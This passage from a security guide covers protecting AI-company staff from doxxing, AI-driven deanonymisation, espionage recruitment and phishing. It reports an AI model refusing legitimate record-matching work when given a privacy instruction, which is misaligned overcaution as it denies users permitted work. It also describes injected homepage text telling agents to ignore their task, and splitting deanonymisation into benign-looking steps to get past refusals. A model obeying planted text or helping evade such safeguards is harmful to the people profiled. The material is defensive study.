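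A reasonable schedule is to check one month after the first requests, then every four months, and again after a move or a house purchase. Each check should search the whole site, since a new profile may appear on a different page under a middle name or former surname. The engineer only needs to record the site, date and result, not the address.

### What removal cannot reach

Web archives may keep an old page after the site has deleted it. Some archives accept removal requests, but the person asking must know that the copy exists. People who bought or downloaded a record before its removal still have it, and so do hackers who stole it in a shop's customer list.

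Relatives' records are the easiest gap to close. A stranger who cannot find an employee's profile may find her husband's, which lists the same address. Every adult in the household should file their own removal requests, and a company that pays for the employee's removal service should offer to pay for the other adults' too. Her parents' address may also stay online, and a stranger who finds nothing else could go there.

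Old copies of a home address stop being useful when the person moves, provided the new address stays out of the same databases. Moving may be worth the cost and disruption for someone facing a serious threat.

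## How to decide what staff and the company publish

Removal requests rarely reach every copy of a page, so a detail is easiest to protect before anyone publishes it. A company or an employee can omit the detail, delay it until it is out of date, generalise it (by naming the city but not the district) or separate it from other details that would give it meaning. All four options have drawbacks, which are justified only if the detail adds to what a stranger can already find. A published paper already links Nella Brandvold to her employer, so taking her name off the staff page would achieve little. Removing her photograph would help more, because a stranger could use it to recognise her outside the office.

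### Staff pages and job advertisements

A staff page that lists everyone gives outsiders the names of engineers who have never published, some of whom have access to the model weights. The company can avoid this by listing only people who deal with the public and letting others ask to be included. It cannot hide its leaders this way. According to Hindustan Times, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby in April 2026 with an envelope marked with a top executive's name and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone.

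A shorter staff page makes recruitment a little harder, because applicants like to see whom they would work with. It also makes it harder for outsiders to reach the right person, though a shared email address for each department mostly solves that. For people who stay on the page, "engineer" is a safer title than one that mentions the system where the model weights are stored.

Staff need a real chance to refuse. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a Chinese student's complaint about university publicity articles, which gave students' names, courses and photographs. The student had objected, but the university published the articles anyway. The most common feeling in the comments was helplessness. An employee may find it just as hard to refuse a manager who wants to publish a team photograph, so the company should ask in writing and treat silence as a refusal.

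Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans as well as its structure. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) inferred Chinese laboratories' strategies from their job descriptions. An advertisement that names a team also exposes staff, because a stranger can search professional profiles for the team's name and find its members. The company can instead advertise for an "infrastructure engineer" and give the team's name at interview, though recruiters will then see more unsuitable applicants. This protects staff only if current team members also use the general title on their own profiles.

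### Author lists and credit

Contribution notes, which record what each author did, can reveal more than the names and email addresses on a paper's first page. A note that someone "maintained the training cluster" identifies a person who may have access to the weights.

Some companies credit nearly everyone. Google's 2025 paper on its Gemini models lists 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. A casual reader is unlikely to notice one name among thousands, but a long list doesn't offer much protection against an automated search. Chen and colleagues paid $3 or less per person for their profiles, and at that price a stranger could profile the whole list for under $10,000.

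Publishing staff names helps their careers and lets outsiders hold a company to account. In 2024, 13 current and former AI company workers published a letter arguing that AI companies' employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (Engadget, *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*). Readers can also judge a safety paper better if they know who wrote it and can ask them questions.

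Yet all the current OpenAI employees who signed that letter did so anonymously, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. Staff can also criticise their employer under their own names without appearing on any author list. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). All three had regularly posted about AI safety on X in the weeks before, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to let staff use their names, but a weaker reason to publish the name of every engineer who maintained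 the computing systems.

Companies that omit names from papers can cite threats against AI staff, but they also have a commercial motive, because rivals recruit from author lists. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (Dow Jones, 2025) reports that Meta's chief executive compiled a list of AI researchers to hire, with pay packages of up to $100 million on offer, and that one of them barely had an online presence beyond influential papers. Staying off social media had not hidden that researcher from recruiters, and perhaps only leaving the papers unsigned would have.

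Leaving names off papers would hinder recruiters only a little. Nearly 70 technical specialists left the Seed model team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, within a year, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tencent can ask them who else is good. The same article puts top pay at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, so an engineer whose name the company hides may lose a great deal of money. If an employer omits names "for safety", staff are likely to ask whether it is protecting them or itself.

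Public examples of AI developers dropping author names to protect staff are hard to find. The closest is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Israel Hayom (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, presents this as part of the company's general secrecy and gives no safety reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules on what staff show in public, partly because of spying and physical attacks, but the reported rules don't cover papers.

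The fairest policy is to let each contributor choose whether a paper lists their name and role, their name alone, or neither. The default for contributors with access to the weights should be a name alone. The company can keep a full private record of contributions and confirm it to a future employer at the person's request. Anyone who is unsure should start without a name, because the company can add one to a later version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

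### Talks and events

A speaker can ask conference organisers to announce the talk but send the room and hour only to registered attendees. This may reduce the audience, and some organisers will refuse, so the speaker should ask before accepting the invitation. The speaker can also leave hotel names and travel times out of public posts with no downside.

Guest lists for dinners and meet-ups expose even attendees who aren't giving talks. Some event sites show the list to everyone, but a company hosting an event can turn this off. Guests then can't see who else is coming, which matters much more at a networking evening than at a lecture.

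### Code

Each change in a public code project usually records a name, email address and time zone, so a few months of changes can show when an engineer travels. Staff can hide their email address by using a substitute from the code-hosting site, but they have to do so before they start, because changing old entries disrupts everyone else who uses the project and leaves the original details in other people's copies.

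The company can also publish each release as a single change from a company account. This removes engineers' names and working hours from the public record, but engineers lose visible credit and outside users can't tell whom to ask about a fault. The method suits internal tools that the company later makes public. For a project that depends on outside volunteers, separate work and hobby accounts are better.

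### Photographs, travel and exercise

An office photograph can show faces, badges, screens and whiteboards. Chen and colleagues note that some platforms automatically read the text in uploaded pictures. A stranger may therefore be able to find a whiteboard by searching for words written on it. According to 世界新聞網, OpenAI tells staff to wipe whiteboards before leaving a meeting room, and Anthropic reminds staff to hide their badges outside the office. The company can take publicity pictures in one room with bare walls and check what each picture shows before anyone posts it, though the pictures will be duller.

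Travel posts show that a home is empty and where its owner is. Waiting until the trip is over avoids both problems, and staff lose only the pleasure of posting at the time. Fitness records need more care because the same route recurs every week. Staff can share the distance and time without the map, and can ask a running club to leave the meeting hour off its public page, as Nella might. An employer shouldn't control private posts, so this part of the policy should be advice.

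### Interviews and chat records

A company that studies how people use AI may want to release interviews or conversations, as Anthropic did with its interview transcripts. Removing names is not enough to hide the speakers' identities, and when the speakers are the company's own staff, colleagues can often recognise them without any tool.

The safest option is to publish findings and keep the records private. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the ETH Zurich tests, notes that earlier research on structured data found generally no other effective protection. However, keeping the records private prevents outside researchers from checking the findings. A compromise is to let approved researchers read the records under a contract that forbids identifying anyone.

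If the company still wants a public release, Lermen and colleagues suggest first testing whether AI agents can identify the people in the data. The company could run the test on participants who agree to it, then cut or rewrite the details that identified them. Even if the agents identify no one, later ones might, since newer models have identified far more interviewees than older ones. The consent form should therefore tell participants that someone may identify them later.

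### Posting under a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that a pseudonym does not provide "meaningful protection online", and that the risk rises with each detail a person posts. Good habits reduce this risk but do not remove it. The tests favoured the searcher, so many accounts are safer than the results suggest, but an engineer cannot know whether theirs is one of them and so cannot safely rely on a pseudonym alone.

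The most useful habit is to share fewer distinctive details. In the film test, people who had discussed many films in both places were far easier to match than those who had discussed only one. An engineer who writes "I play an instrument" reveals much less than one who writes about restoring harmoniums every week. But sharing less makes hobby forums less rewarding, since people join them to discuss those details.

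Staff should also never reuse a name or picture across sites. Chen and colleagues found that many people keep the same or a similar nickname on different sites. A distinctive nickname works almost like a surname, so each site should have a different one, preferably a dull one that thousands of others might choose.

Keeping topics on separate accounts limits what any one account reveals. The account about harmoniums should never mention AI, and the account about AI should avoid events that have a public list of participants. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone posts a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email with the names covered, and says it is their first paper. In another post, they praise the food near campus. The site displays their city, which has only one university, so a reader can find their name through the conference's list of accepted papers. Writing "I had a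 paper accepted this year" would have been safer. Likes and follows need the same care, because they can reveal political views that the person never writes down.

Anyone who posts under a pseudonym should assume that their employer, their family or a hostile stranger may one day connect the posts to them. Someone with a serious complaint about their company should get legal advice before posting it, since a pseudonym offers little protection against dismissal.

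### Rewriting text to hide its author

Programs can recognise a person's habits of wording and punctuation, and an AI model can rewrite a text to disguise them. *I Am No One* (2026) tested a method in which a small model describes a person's style from five writing samples, then uses the description to rewrite new text in a less recognisable style. The test used the F1 score to measure how well a program could still name the author. This score combines precision and recall, and reaches 100 when the program makes no mistakes.

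| Version of the text | F1 score of the program naming the author |
|---|---|
| Original | 66.45 |
| Ordinary AI paraphrase | 53.10 |
| ALISON, an earlier disguising method | 29.53 |
| Rewriting guided by the style description | 26.02 |

An ordinary paraphrase reduces the program's success by only a fifth, while the guided method reduces it by about three fifths. ALISON was nearly as effective but produced much clumsier sentences. The small model is open and can run on the writer's own computer, so nobody else has to see the original.

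Results for students' posts were less encouraging. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) found that most rewriting methods left similar levels of risk on two collections where they preserved style to a similar degree. This suggests that rewriting protects an author only to the extent that it changes their style.

A long posting history weakens the disguise further. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tries to address this problem. Suppose a program compares one rewritten post with writing samples from the real author and one other person, and picks the real author 55% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 posts picks the real author about 84% of the time.

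Rewriting also leaves the facts in place, and the ETH Zurich system relied mainly on facts. A post about harmoniums near a water tower still mentions both after a model has reworded the rest. Staff should remove identifying facts first, and use rewriting only if they have published a lot under their own name that a program could compare with the post.

### Removing metadata and cross-links

Chen and colleagues recommend that websites automatically strip hidden data, such as an author's name or a camera's location, from files on upload, so nobody has to remember to do it. They also recommend that publishers stop linking people's profiles on different sites without permission. They did not measure how much either step would help, but stripping hidden data takes almost no effort and a company can apply it to its whole website.

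Removing links from a profile does not stop a search that can work from the rest of the page. In the ETH Zurich tests, an agent identified about two thirds of a group of Hacker News users even though the team had removed personal web addresses, usernames and code repositories from their profiles. The team had left in institutions, interests and the names of people the users knew.

### Text planted to confuse agents

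Some people hide text on their homepages to disrupt AI agents that read them. Chen and colleagues tested text that told the agent to ignore its task, text containing invented facts, and both together, against four models. The most effective combination of text and model disrupted the agent in 0.23% of attempts, and most combinations had no effect. The agent handled each page through narrow tasks, such as listing facts in a fixed format, so planted instructions had little chance to change what it did. Newer or simpler agents might behave differently, but staff can't count on that.

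### Privacy instructions and refusals

Instructions not to identify people work much better when the person running the agent wants them to. Ko and colleagues added such an instruction to their InferLink test, which gives models two small tables that have one person in common. The results table shows how often the models linked that person's records and how well they completed the task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

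| Request | Model | People linked, before and after | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82 → 75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87 → 77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97 → 92 |
| Find a specified person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 77 → 60 |
| Find a specified person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87 → 82 |
| Find a specified person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99 → 45 |

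For ordinary analysis, the instruction prevented most accidental linkage and lowered performance by five to ten points. An AI developer whose agents work with staff surveys or access records should accept that loss. Claude 4.5's performance fell further because it refused legitimate work as well as the linking, so a team that must match records, for example to investigate fraud, needs a separate set-up with its own controls.

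A stranger who builds a profiling tool writes its instructions and will leave out the one about privacy. Even adding it may not help. Chen and colleagues told the models in their profiling agent to refuse privacy-related tasks, but the models carried on at every stage, except that GPT-4o failed or refused 6.88% of the time at the reasoning stage. The requests in InferLink clearly involved matching people, whereas each step of the profiling agent looked like routine office work.

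Refusals built into AI models have the same weakness. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block deanonymisation, because a searcher can split it into summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask for every day. Li got past safeguards in a similar way to identify Anthropic's interviewees. Du and colleagues point out that someone who is refused can also switch to an open model on their own computer.

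Refusals may still stop an angry person who asks a chatbot once and gives up. Lermen and colleagues suggest that providers also monitor for misuse, and that websites limit how fast anyone can download users' posts. Unlike most employers, an AI developer can monitor its own service for repeated attempts to identify its staff, though it cannot see what people ask its competitors' models.

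## How to recognise and handle approaches by spies and false recruiters

Even if a company carefully edits what it publishes, a foreign intelligence service can learn that Nella Brandvold works on speech models and write to her. The first message will probably look like a normal professional one, such as a job offer or a request for comments on a paper, and she can rarely tell from it whether the sender is honest. But hostile approaches tend to follow a sequence, and the later steps are easier to recognise than the first.

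### The stages of an approach

According to *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the security services of the Five Eyes countries, Chinese military intelligence officers or their helpers pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms that claim to be outside China. They advertise jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the applicants by how likely each is to have sensitive information.

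Recruiters used to write to the people they had chosen, but they increasingly advertise jobs and wait for targets to apply, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Applicants send a full CV, which usually contains more information than a public profile, and they may be less wary because they made first contact.

If there is an interview, it takes place online, and the recruiter hides their identity while asking about the applicant's contacts. The applicant then writes a trial report on a fairly harmless subject, such as international trade. Next, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Each report pays a few hundred to several thousand dollars, often from a stranger's account, and more sensitive material pays more.

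The small paid report matters most to the recruiter. It gets the writer used to supplying information for money, shows how they respond to being paid, and leaves them with a payment they may not want their employer to discover. New Zealand's intelligence service (NZSIS) says in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time people realise who is asking, they have often shared something they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

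MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had described similar methods in an alert to Parliament in November 2025. It named two online headhunter profiles that it believed were working for Chinese intelligence officers, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. The alert is not public, but The Bureau's *China's Secret Police Offering Western Government Insiders Big Cash for "Low-Level Information"* quotes it at length. Officers "offer large financial incentives for seemingly low-level information", and they study a target's contacts to cultivate someone one step removed. At an AI company, that person could be an assistant, a contractor or a former colleague. Britain's security minister told MPs that China has a "low threshold" for what it considers valuable, according to STV News' *MPs and Lords warned by MI5 over Chinese espionage using recruitment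 headhunters*. China's embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication", according to Elliott's *Revealed*.

False recruiters can also try to steal passwords. Two supposed consultancies contacted reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists after it published an investigation of China's repression abroad, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. One offered $300 per article plus bonuses. When its representative moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different name. The other asked for "professional insights" on a document and sent a link to it that resembled ones Chinese state-backed attackers had used to steal information.

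Nobody has shown how often these methods succeed. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026) reports that a researcher named Lesser found about 100 fake recruiting websites but no clear sign of how many people they had persuaded to share secrets. The Five Eyes bulletin mentions prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn clearances but gives no numbers.

An approach to an AI engineer might follow the same course. The details below are invented.

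| Stage | What Nella sees | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An advertisement for a "speech technology analyst", no experience of consulting required | Look the company up in an official register and leave the names of internal systems off her CV |
| Pretext | A consultant offers a paid call about voice AI for an unnamed client | Ask who the client is, and ask her employer whether she may do it |
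| Rapport | The consultant praises her latest paper and turns out to be a runner too | Remember that both facts are on public pages |
| Small request | $400 for two pages based on published research | Decline unless her employer has approved the work |
| Larger request | $3,000 for a description of how her team chooses training data, sent through an encrypted app | Stop replying, keep the messages and report them |

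### The evidence on AI staff

The two official documents mainly concern people with access to government secrets. The Five Eyes bulletin puts holders of security clearances and military personnel first, and MI5 wrote to politicians and their staff. The Canadian edition of the bulletin also warns that foreign services recruit people in sensitive private-sector and academic jobs, along with their friends and relatives. Evidence about AI developers comes mostly from journalists and security companies, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

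The best-supported account of a personal approach comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's investigation, reports that a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026 and said she came from a small Californian town near the one where he grew up. Key4biz adds that she claimed to share his interest in climbing, and that he met her again near his hotel the day after refusing a dinner invitation. He felt something was wrong and reported her. Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy.

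A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, so the meeting and Google's conclusion are fairly well established. The woman's identity and employer have not been established, and the published accounts mention no charges. She may have learned the engineer's home town and hobbies from public sources, since people often post these details, but nobody has reported how she knew them.

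A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance or sex to obtain information, had nearly doubled in a year, but gave no starting number. Staff who have just heard warnings about seduction also report more encounters, so the real increase may be smaller. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in its latest annual report, up from 2,700. Over the same period, the number of suspicious contacts that contractors reported fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. Neither figure measures how often spies approach people, and neither covers AI companies alone.

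In one widely repeated story, a stranger befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground, chats about work and turns out to be a spy. This is a scenario OpenAI uses to train staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, carried by Mint. The company also tells them about a US diplomat in Russia to whose hotel room spies sent a blond woman with champagne, then a redhead, then a young man. The Journal's account of the training comes from unnamed people familiar with it and describes what OpenAI fears, which is weaker evidence than a report of what has happened to its staff. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

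Hostile emails leave better evidence than other approaches because security companies can examine them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group it calls TA419 first sent experts harmless invitations to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or help with a Senate report on export controls. The group sent a link only to people who replied. A message in an Anthropic employee's name dates from February 2026, five months before the main campaign. The attackers targeted policy experts at think tanks, universities and law firms, so the campaign is only indirect evidence of a threat to AI developers' own staff.

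Two years ago, another China-linked group wrote to people working on generative AI, including OpenAI employees, according to ITPro. OpenAI's *Influence and Cyber Operations* (2024) says that the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help and attached malicious software. OpenAI's systems blocked the emails sent to work addresses, but the group also emailed personal ones.

Courts have confirmed that foreign states recruit employees of technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private data about the kingdom's critics. An OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room has pleaded not guilty and has not been charged with acting for a foreign government.

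### Checking who is writing

Proofpoint advises people to treat unexpected requests for their expertise as a possible first step in a deception and to check them through an independent channel, using contact details the sender did not supply. If Nella gets an email from a professor inviting her to join a committee, she can find the professor's university page herself and call the department. Replying to the email would not confirm who sent it, because an impostor could answer, and any phone number in the signature may also be the impostor's.

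The company directory is the quickest independent way to check a message that appears to come from a colleague. In an alert about people who impersonate senior American officials, the FBI likewise advises against assuming that a message is authentic. The impostors have also written to officials' relatives and acquaintances, so an employee's family should know how to reach the employee to check an urgent request before acting on it.

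Official lists of warning signs help less than they once did. The Canadian advice tells people to look for spelling mistakes, generic job descriptions, stock photographs and offers that are too good to be true. But language models now write fluent messages, and image generators can produce a new face that no image search will find elsewhere. High pay isn't a useful warning sign either, because honest recruiters in this industry also offer very high pay. Shared contacts are weak evidence that a recruiter is genuine, since fake recruiters collect them to look legitimate.

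Honest recruiters also trigger many of these warnings. Suppose Nella receives 200 messages from recruiters in a year and one is hostile. A checklist that catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag about ten honest messages that year, so a flagged message has about a 1 in 12 chance of being hostile. A flag therefore justifies about five minutes of checking.

Staff can judge an approach better by what the person asks for than by who they seem to be. An honest headhunter doesn't need to know which systems an employee can access, and an honest client will accept that the employer must approve paid work. A company can require staff to get approval before doing outside consulting and to report anyone who offers money for non-public information, whatever that person's nationality or credentials. The approval rule will cost some staff extra income, because some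 legitimate research firms pay specialists for calls with investors. Engineers who want to change jobs also need to discuss their work in general terms, so the company should say plainly that ordinary interviews need neither approval nor a report.

Verification is harder face to face. Elicitation means drawing out confidential information through ordinary conversation. Someone may claim a shared background, offer a small secret of their own or say something wrong about a model so that an expert corrects it. Researchers find it hard to resist correcting such mistakes. Staff can prepare a dull answer in advance, such as "I can only talk about what's in the paper", then ask the other person about their own work. An honest stranger will usually accept the change of subject. Anyone who returns to the same question three times is worth reporting.

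MI5's guidance for politicians, reported by The Japan Times (2025), suggests keeping track of "odd social interactions" and being wary of "overt flattery". Writing down the date, place and questions asked at each meeting helps because the first often looks innocent and the pattern becomes clear at the second, as it did for the Google engineer.

### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

Even a careful person may eventually follow a bad link, so the login itself has to stay secure when that happens. TA419 used a fake Microsoft login page that immediately passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft. Microsoft accepted them, and the attackers kept the session cookie, a small file that websites use to recognise a browser that has already logged in. The page also ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer. To fool victims who checked the web address,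 it drew an imitation browser window whose address bar showed the right one.

Passkeys, which Proofpoint recommends, defeat this method. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone, computer or small security device. The website sends a random challenge at each login and the device signs it, but the browser allows this only at the web address where the person created the key. A fake page has a different address, so it gets nothing useful even if it fools the person.

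Passkeys protect against fake login pages only if the company also switches off weaker ways of logging in. Otherwise an attacker can use a fake page to claim that the passkey has failed and ask for a password and code instead. The help desk needs an equally strict procedure for lost devices, since an impostor may phone and ask for a new login. Staff should also use passkeys on their private email, because attackers write to personal addresses and can use a private account to impersonate its owner.

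Passkeys are the best first purchase for a security lead because they work even if nobody notices the attack. But they don't stop someone from opening a malicious attachment, as in the 2024 emails, or from describing secrets in a paid report.

### Conferences, travel and logos

OpenAI tells staff to use screen privacy filters on public transport and to avoid company logos outside the office. Both rules address a method alleged in the case against Igor D'iu, who has pleaded not guilty. According to an FBI affidavit reported by the L.A. Times, he was told to visit a coffee shop near OpenAI's office, identify the company's employees and photograph their laptop screens. The indictment includes pictures he allegedly took of employees and their computers.

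A company logo makes staff easy to identify, and leaving it off has little downside. Going without one helps less near the office, where anyone can watch who leaves the building, so staff need to keep confidential work off their screens in nearby cafés even when they wear nothing that identifies them. A privacy filter blocks the view from the side but not from directly behind.

According to IANS, advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026 ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. The advice about bars is easy to follow, but avoiding strangers defeats the purpose of a conference, where researchers go to meet people they don't know. Staff who find one rule absurd may ignore the others. It would be better to ask them to discuss only published work with strangers and to report anyone who pursues them afterwards.

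Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. This would discriminate by sex and marital status, which is unlawful in many places, and it rests on a poor guess about who is vulnerable. A married employee may have more to fear from an affair being exposed, and not all approaches involve romance. Companies can reduce the risk for every traveller by sending people in pairs where possible, giving them a number to call at any hour and supplying a travel laptop that holds no confidential files.

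Staff invited to speak abroad with expenses paid should verify the organiser before accepting. A colleague who has attended the same event is usually the best source. Staff should also know in advance how to refuse requests that go beyond the talk, such as a private meeting with an unnamed sponsor.

### Reporting early and without blame

The Google engineer had only an impression, not proof, when he reported the woman at the gym, but that was enough for the security team to investigate. A company that wants such reports should ask for them explicitly, because most people hesitate to accuse a stranger on a feeling. One email address or phone number is enough if someone answers within a working day and tells the person who made the report what happened next, even if nothing suspicious turned up.

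In a poster, Britain's NPSA asks staff to recognise suspicious online profiles, realise the potential threat, report the profiles and remove them from their network. Employees should save the messages and report the profile before removing it, because removing a contact can delete the conversation. An earlier version of the guidance, CPNI's *Think before you link*, warns that hostile actors often pose as recruiters or talent agents. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) refers job-seekers to NPSA's *Applicant Beware* guidance. In the United States, NCSC publishes short bulletins on foreign intelligence threats, including one for technology start-ups.

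The most valuable reports of suspicious approaches come from people who have already made a mistake. Suppose Nella wrote the $400 report, accepted the money and then received the $3,000 request. If she expects to lose her job, she may say nothing, and the recruiter can use her secret against her. If the company has promised in writing not to discipline staff who report early and honestly, she can come forward while the damage is still small. The promise can't cover someone who knowingly sold secrets, and the company must say so, or staff will later accuse it of setting a trap.

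Britain's National Security Act also makes it an offence, in some circumstances, to obtain a material benefit such as money from a foreign intelligence service. The Bureau reports that MI5's alert warned that sharing even unclassified information could lead to prosecution. An employee who has accepted money or shared information may need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers act for the company. Employees would be more likely to report early if the company paid for a first consultation.

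Reports become much more useful when somebody compares them. One message from a small consultancy is unremarkable, but six engineers who all work on computing infrastructure receiving the same message suggests that the sender has a list. The security team can then warn the others on the list and give the details to the authorities. The bulletin directs people in the United States to the FBI, and its Canadian edition directs people in Canada to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

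Some developers are hiring people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers may recognise patterns that a software company would miss. But they come from organisations that vet their staff continuously, and engineers who feel that the security team is studying them will report less to it.

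### What training achieves

Companies usually respond to these threats with training, but the best trials of anti-phishing training have found small effects. In the largest recent trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California San Diego sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system over eight months. They randomly assigned staff to no training or to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked on a bad link.

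Trained employees failed the tests less often than untrained ones, but by less than two percentage points. Staff who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the page that appeared after a mistake. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they had chosen to finish it and may already have been more careful.

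The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half the employees had clicked on at least one link.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes an earlier trial that followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training people after they clicked on phishing emails did not make them more resistant and may have made them less so. But employees who had a button for reporting suspicious emails kept using it throughout the trial, and together they detected new campaigns quickly.

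Suppose a company has 30 engineers who can access the model weights, and each has a 10% chance of clicking on a convincing message. Training lowers that to 8%. If an attacker writes to all 30 and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 96% to 92%. Even if each engineer's chance were 2%, it would be 45%. Training therefore cannot be the main protection against stolen passwords, and money is better spent first on passkeys and on limiting what a single account can access.

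The results for hospital staff may not apply to AI engineers. Engineers may know more about computers, but attackers would also write better messages to them than to 19,500 strangers. The trials also measured clicks rather than conversations, and it is unknown whether a talk about spies who approach people at playgrounds makes anyone more discreet. People probably remember a clear instruction better than a general warning, so spending ten minutes on whom to call and what to report is sensible, while an annual hour of cautionary tales is harder to justify.

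Companies should also judge phishing tests by the time between the arrival of the simulated attack and the first report, rather than by the click rate. This time shows how long a real attacker would have before the security team could block the page. A falling click rate may only mean that the latest test email was unconvincing. Publishing the names of people who clicked would discourage reporting.

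### Suspicion by nationality

Counter-espionage programmes can easily end up targeting foreigners. Victor Shih, the China specialist who warned companies against a witch hunt, told the L.A. Times that many Chinese people at Californian companies already feel like targets, and that some complain that suspicion has kept them from being promoted. Staff who feel suspected are also less likely to report an approach.

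There are security reasons to pay attention to particular countries. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing more than 2,000 pages on the company's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. Intelligence services can also pressure people through relatives who live under their control. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a national security weakness.

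But nationality is a very poor way to choose whom to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 of a company's 400 staff come from one country, and that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign service, compared with 1 in 10,000 for each of their colleagues. Even with this tenfold difference, there would be an 89% chance that none of the 120 was a spy, and the company would have put them all under suspicion. It would also overlook the other 280, although other states and rival companies spy too, and the Five Eyes bulletin warns citizens of the five countries about recruiters who specifically target them.

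The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, identified 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions, and several of those prosecutions collapsed. By 2021, about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though others were awaiting trial or were out of reach abroad.

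The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official who reviewed it said he had found no cases that prosecutors brought out of prejudice, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire*, and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, Shih's fear of driving innocent scientists away looks well founded.

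A company can protect itself with rules based on access and conduct. Everyone who can reach the model weights should follow the same rules on outside work, travel laptops and reports of unusual contacts, wherever they were born. An inquiry into someone should start from something they did, such as copying files unrelated to their job or hiding a payment. The security team should write down the reason before it investigates further, and a second reviewer who doesn't know the person's name or nationality should decide whether the reason is good enough.

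The law sometimes prevents a company from treating all staff the same. American export rules can require a licence before a company shares certain controlled technology with nationals of some countries, even when they work in the United States. The company's lawyers should treat those rules as a licensing matter, explain them to the people affected and keep them out of the security team's judgement of who is trustworthy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. Before accepting it, a company should ask which criteria the agencies use, in case they also treat staff differently by nationality.

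Staff with relatives in a country that pressures its citizens abroad may want advice, and the company can offer it to everyone so that nobody has to identify themselves by asking. Once a year, someone outside the security team should count the inquiries into staff by nationality and read the written reasons for each. With only five or six inquiries a year, an uneven count could be due to chance, so the reasons matter more than the totals. If the same conduct led to an inquiry for a Chinese engineer and a friendly reminder for a Canadian one, the company is investigating people because of their nationality.

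## How to respond to threats, published addresses and coercion

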